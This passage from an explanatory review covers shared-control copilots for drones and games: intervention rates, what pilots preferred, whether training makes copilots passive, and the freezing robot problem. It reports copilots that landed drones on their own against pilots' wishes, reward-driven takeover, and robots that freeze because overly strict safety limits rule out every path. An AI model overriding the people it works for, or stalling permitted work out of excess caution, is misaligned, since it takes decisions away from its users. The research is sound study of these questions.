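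The studies measure intervention in different ways, so their rates are hard to compare. Tan and colleagues' penalty method came close to the best possible score in a Super Mario game while overriding 21 percent of the simulated player's commands. Backman and colleagues' 2022 study measured how much each copilot changed the drone velocity the pilot requested. Their own copilot changed it by 0.22 on average and missed the target by 8 centimetres. Javdani and colleagues' method changed it by 0.41 and missed by 40 centimetres, and Reddy and colleagues' changed it by 0.57 and missed by 33 centimetres.

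The copilot that intervened least was therefore the most accurate. But the comparison favours it, because the other two methods came from different tasks. Javdani and colleagues' method, for example, ignores a drone's momentum, so when the drone overshot and drifted towards the wrong platform, the method rated that platform as more likely to be the pilot's target.

### What pilots preferred

People generally liked help that they hardly noticed. In Backman and colleagues' 2022 study, 29 percent of participants said they liked the copilot's subtlety most, and some hadn't noticed it at all. But 18 percent disliked the way the copilot landed the drone by itself once a platform was near. In a study the year before, participants complained about a copilot that forced a landing, even though the landing succeeded.

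*From Novice to Skilled* lists "passiveness", meaning giving as little help as necessary and leaving important decisions to the pilot, among the three qualities that participants in all these drone studies favoured. Participants were happy for the copilot to line the drone up with the platform automatically, even though this took a good deal of control away from them, but they objected when it decided that it was time to land. They seem to have wanted authority over the decisions, and a copilot that did nothing would give them no more of it than an active one that left the decisions to them.

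McMahan and colleagues' results fit this. Their participants felt more in control with the selective copilot than with the always-active one, and found the game easier. Players in Reddy and colleagues' 12-person study valued the help in avoiding crashes, but found the copilot somewhat inconsistent and too aggressive in steadying the craft.

When a copilot's help is subtle, users may not know what it is doing, and 21 percent of participants in the 2022 study disliked this. Backman and colleagues then added red and green lights that the copilot used to signal whether the drone was in a good position. Participants ranked this version first, and it cut the time they needed for a photograph by 19 percent.

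Sometimes the person became passive instead. On one short mission the copilot was slow to show a green light, and some participants hovered over the platform waiting for it when they would otherwise have tried to land. In the 2022 study, participants took less care as they came to trust the copilot. Their average landing error with it rose from 8 to 11 centimetres over the session, whereas they improved with practice when they landed without it. Four of the five failed landings with the copilot came in the last four attempts.

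### Do copilots become passive through training?

A well-trained copilot should help little when the goal is uncertain and more as the goal becomes clear. The copilot in Backman and colleagues' 2022 study did this without an explicit confidence threshold. It barely changed the pilot's commands when the drone was more than 1.5 metres from its target, helped more as the drone approached, and helped less over the last 30 centimetres, where little correction was needed.

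In the main results of these studies, no copilot stopped intervening because its rewards were noisy or the goal was hidden. Tan and colleagues came close to encouraging this when they set target intervention rates of 0, 10 and 20 percent, but their copilots kept intervening and scored well above the unaided pilots. The researchers count the continued intervention as a limitation, because the method can't serve a user who wants very little help.

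Copilots whose training went badly tended to do too much. In *From Novice to Skilled*, the version with the standard training algorithm failed to track whether it had already taken a photograph, and took 3.25 for every one the simulated pilot requested. The same paper warns that a large reward at the end of a task can lead a copilot to take over, as it did with the automatic landings. Taking over is the opposite of learned passivity, but it also comes from an outcome signal.

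The copilot in the 2022 study learned with two networks, an actor that chose its commands and a critic that estimated how good they were. The best evidence about noise comes from an experiment in which the researchers gave the critic the simulated pilot's goal but withheld it from the actor. They could do this because the critic was needed only during training. The change left the rewards and the copilot's own information the same, but it removed noise from the critic's training. Without the goal, the critic is trained on data in which the same move near the same platform earns points on one flight and loses them on the next.

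| Who saw the goal in training | Average landing error |
|---|---|
| No copilot | 0.362 m |
| Neither network | 0.109 m |
| The critic only | 0.053 m |
| Both networks | 0.042 m |

Hiding the goal from the critic made the copilot much worse. By the end of training, that copilot landed the drone safely on the correct platform only 55 percent of the time, a rate that the versions whose critic was given the goal had reached in the first 22 percent of training. But it still cut the unaided pilot's landing error by 70 percent, so the noise made it less skilled without making it stop helping. The researchers reported each version's accuracy but not how strongly it intervened, so the copilot could have intervened somewhat less without anyone noticing.

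The same change would be easy to try on the Minecraft assistant, since the training program has access to every blueprint. PPO's baseline would remove less of the noise than this critic did, because it doesn't evaluate individual actions.

Training with an erratic pilot did not appear to discourage copilots from helping. Reddy and colleagues trained copilots with different simulated pilots, then paired each copilot with a pilot who was slow to change commands. This pilot landed 15 percent of the time alone. The rate was 29 percent with a copilot trained with a pilot who did nothing, 31 percent with one trained with a similarly slow pilot, and 38 percent with one trained with a pilot who often pressed the wrong key. Each figure comes from 100 games, which is too few to rank the copilots.

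The signal lights are the closest case to learned passivity. The copilot lost 0.07 points for each step with a light on and none for leaving it off. Some versions without the final design's shared memory network flashed the lights at random or left them on after the task was over, and some ignored them completely. An assistant that loses points for every signal and hasn't learned when signals are useful has an incentive to stop signalling. Backman and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they blame the missing memory.

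Copilots seem to differ from the building assistant on the four tests. Early in training, the null action probably didn't get more reward than the average attempt, at least with weak pilots, although the studies don't report those early rewards. People playing Lunar Lander alone crashed 86 percent of the time, so a copilot that left their commands alone would have received very little reward. In Minecraft, by contrast, the simulated person could complete most of a house without help, and an idle assistant lost no reward.

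The copilots could also do the task, and the experiment with the critic suggests that less noise makes them more accurate. Most of their restraint came from thresholds, penalties and rules that designers chose, so the robotics evidence is mainly about deliberate caution.

Schaff and Walter's copilot is a useful contrast because they trained it with a version of PPO, the algorithm that failed in Minecraft. Their training objective gives the return a weight of λ/(1 + λ) and the size of the correction a weight of 1/(1 + λ). λ rises while the return is below the required threshold. As λ goes from 1 to 9, the return's share of the weight grows from half to nine-tenths. If the copilot did nothing while the pilot kept crashing, the pressure to act would grow. Its reward also didn't depend on the pilot's goal, so this was an easier problem than helping to build a house without knowing the design.

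These experiments used small networks trained for one task. Most date from 2018 to 2024, though *From Novice to Skilled* appeared in a journal in 2025. The experiments are better evidence about how the rules for sharing control behave than about what a current copilot could do, and none was designed to look for learned passivity.

### The freezing robot problem

A robot can also stop because its planner classifies every available path as unsafe. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*, and it typically happens in crowds.

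Suppose a delivery robot may take a path only if the chance of a collision is below 1 percent. Ten people are walking nearby, and the robot predicts that each has an independent 0.5 percent chance of getting in the way, whichever path it takes. The total risk is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9 percent, so no path is allowed. The planner treats standing still as safe, so the robot stays where it is until the crowd thins out.

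People usually step aside for one another, and they would probably do so for the robot, but its predictions left this out. If people making way would prevent nine in ten of those possible collisions, the true risk is about 0.5 percent and the robot could go. Better predictions would get it moving. A looser safety limit would too, but it would also let the robot take paths that really are dangerous.

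This robot would freeze the first time someone switched it on in a crowd, without having learned anything from rewards. It would pass the second of the four tests, because it would usually get through if an engineer made it move. So success under compulsion alone can't establish learned passivity. The fourth test distinguishes this freezing from learned passivity, because the robot froze before any reward training.

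A copilot with a strict safety limit could similarly keep a vehicle from moving. Schaff and Walter point out that cancelling the driver's commands and keeping the car stationary is a trivial way to avoid collisions. They penalize large corrections partly for this reason. A penalty on intervention can therefore keep the vehicle moving, even though it makes the copilot less active.
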